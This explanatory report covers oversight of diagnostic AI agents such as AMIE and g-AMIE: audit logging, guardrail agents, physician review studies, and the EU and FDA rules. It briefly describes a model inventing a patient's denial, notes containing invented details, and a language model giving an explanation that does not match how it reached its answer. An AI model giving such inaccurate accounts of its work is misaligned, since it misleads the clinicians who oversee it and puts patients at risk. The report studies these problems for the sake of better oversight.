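| Effort was a candidate question but scored lower than pressing on the chest | The score ignored danger | Score questions by expected loss |
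| The profile listed pain on effort as denied | The model invented an answer | Check each denial against the patient's words |

The log also helps other patients. If the fault began with a new prompt version, the hospital can find and call everyone with chest pain who talked to that version and whose gap about effort was still open at the end. With transcripts alone, someone would have to read every conversation and would not know which version had produced it.

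An investigator should also find out what the clinician received and when, because missing a warning in the summary requires a different remedy from never getting the summary. In the clinic study, some clinicians had no chance to read AMIE's output before the visit.

Even a complete log has limits. An entry may not be what caused the model's next step. The investigator can test this by editing and replaying the turn, but only if the developer has kept the old model available. The log also cannot prove that asking the missing question would have saved the patient. In this report's invented figures, one in five patients with acute coronary syndrome would have answered that effort does not bring on the pain.

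### Privacy, storage and reading time

Storage is the smallest burden. If each turn takes 100 kilobytes, or roughly 16,000 words, a 30-turn conversation takes 3 megabytes. Logs for all 1,452 urgent visits that the Boston practice scheduled during the study would take about 4.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Photographs and especially video would need much more.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A log contains every diagnosis the agent considered, including those it dropped. For a woman with sore wrists, the log might list gonorrhoea as a possible cause for several turns, although the agent never mentioned the disease to her. Many of the clinic's patients were already unsure whether the chat was confidential, and a fuller record gives them more reason to worry.

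Removing identifying details also takes a lot of work. In the clinic study, a hospital employee removed them from each transcript by hand, and a second team member checked the result before it went to Google. A log that repeats the patient profile at every turn would multiply that work. Storing one full copy of the profile and then only the changes would reduce it. So would keeping the log at the hospital and opening it only after a complaint or for a planned audit.

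Clinicians will not read such a log before a ten-minute appointment, so they need a page with the differential, the evidence for and against each disease, and the important open questions. The full log can remain available to whoever investigates an error.

### History taking without advice

A physician watched every chat in the clinic study, which would be too expensive for routine use. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an arrangement in which the physician reviews the case later. Their system, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, takes the history but must not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has three agents:

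- The dialogue agent takes a history, asks questions to test its differential, and then summarizes the facts for the patient to correct.
- The guardrail agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if necessary.
- The note agent writes up the case in a standard medical format: what the patient reported, what anyone measured or observed, the assessment, and the plan. It then drafts a message to the patient.

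The reviewing physician sees all this on one screen, called the clinician cockpit, which the team designed with ten physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The screen has no separate panel for questions the agent left open.

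This separation keeps a licensed physician responsible for the advice but delays it. Telling the patient with chest pain to go to an emergency department is a tailored recommendation, so on a strict reading g-AMIE would have to leave it to the physician. A real service would need an exception for emergencies. The reviewing physicians also complained in interviews that the system gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

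### The oversight study's results

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

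| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (auto-rater) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

The figures for advice depend on what counts as advice, which is not always clear. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE dialogues agreed on 80%. The raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice, but in one borderline case it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

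The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of how good they are at their jobs. Physicians learn to connect history taking with diagnosis and to tell patients what they think. In the study, they had to suppress that habit while working in a chat window, without training. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, themselves warn against treating the results as a measure of clinical skill.

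Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in the 2024 AMIE study spent conducting a whole text consultation, but the two studies had different physicians. Within the g-AMIE study, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer.

### Whether clinicians catch errors or defer

Oversight meant to catch the agent's mistakes did not reliably improve the diagnosis in this study. The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's differential better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' differential in 12 scenarios and that of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. The independent panel judged that reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 26 scenarios.

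Part of the difference arises because a differential that is already good has more room to get worse than to get better, whoever edits it. The reviewers and the panel may also have had different ideas of what a note is for, since some edits were made for billing or to help the next clinician, not to improve the diagnosis.

The reviewers did better with factual errors. About one g-AMIE note in eight contained invented or misremembered details, a rate similar to the clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues read the edits and report that reviewers consistently corrected these errors. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find that error by comparing the note with the transcript beside it.

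The transcript is much less helpful for finding questions that should have been asked but weren't. Each scenario had ten warning signs that an examiner would want covered, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so the remaining 36% are not all mistakes. But a reviewer who wants to know which omissions matter has to think of the missing questions unaided. A short list of gaps on the screen might help, and the team could test this by showing it to half of the reviewers.

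Reviewers reported a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they saw, so they were not deferring blindly. They didn't know which notes came from an AI, so the study can't show whether they would defer to one in particular. In the clinic study the clinicians did know, and some supervising physicians warned that colleagues might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its diagnosis, but that study had no way to measure this. Researchers could test it directly by planting known errors in some notes, telling half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the notes, and counting how many errors each group corrects.

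### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Diagnostic software generally needs one under EU device law, so a commercial version of AMIE would very probably be high-risk. The Act separately lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

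| Duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically throughout its lifetime. The developer and the organization using it keep the logs under their control for at least six months. |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The organization using the system can interpret its output. The instructions cover accuracy, known limits and how to read the logs. |
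| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it. |

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that was in force by 29 July according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The date for systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, is 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards they need before the duties begin. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also lists a relief mechanism for particular sectors, so the duties on medical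 devices could still become lighter. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for an investigation. The clinic study waited eight weeks to settle each patient's final diagnosis, and a complaint or lawsuit can take far longer to begin. A hospital would be wise to keep the logs as long as the medical record they belong to.

### The FDA's guidance

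In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes some software for clinicians from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the exclusion. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
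2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing their judgment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The version of AMIE that reads skin photographs and heart tracings fails the first criterion. The clinic version fails the third because it presents possible diagnoses to patients. The guidance states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces this passage in full. Device status brings a product under the FDA's device rules, which can include review before sale, but it doesn't ban the product. The agency chooses not to enforce these rules for some low-risk software.

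The guidance offers little further help to developers of patient-facing agents. It refers them to older policies, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer tools and AI among the subjects the guidance leaves unresolved.

g-AMIE has a better case for exclusion, since it works from text and sends its differential to a physician. The guidance accepts software that gives a clinician a differential based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Whether the interview with the patient changes this is less clear.

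Software that advises on our patient with chest pain would not qualify for the exclusion, because the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. One of its examples is software that identifies patients who may be having a heart attack from reported changes on a heart tracing and blood results. That software is a device even though it uses only reports. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a clinician to consider, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

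To support independent review, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. For each patient, the output should also include relevant facts and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing data. The agency wants the most important information to come first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading the clinician.

### How far the rules reach the internal state

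Neither set of rules mentions a diagnostic agent's internal state. The AI Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A developer could argue that logging patient messages, replies and error reports is enough. An authority could answer that nobody can trace why the agent missed a heart emergency without the gap list and the stopping check. The technical standards may settle the question.

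The FDA's recommendation on unknowns comes closer to covering the gap list, and showing AMIE's list would be a natural way to follow it. But the recommendation concerns what the clinician sees alongside the software's output, so a developer could show the final list and delete every earlier version. It is also advice on how software can qualify for the exclusion from the device definition. A patient-facing agent is already a device, and the guidance does not set out what records a device must keep.

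The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to each patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. CaRDI could show its calculation for a patient, because a program carries it out. A language model could write an explanation in the same form that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and a clinician couldn't tell the two apart by reading them.
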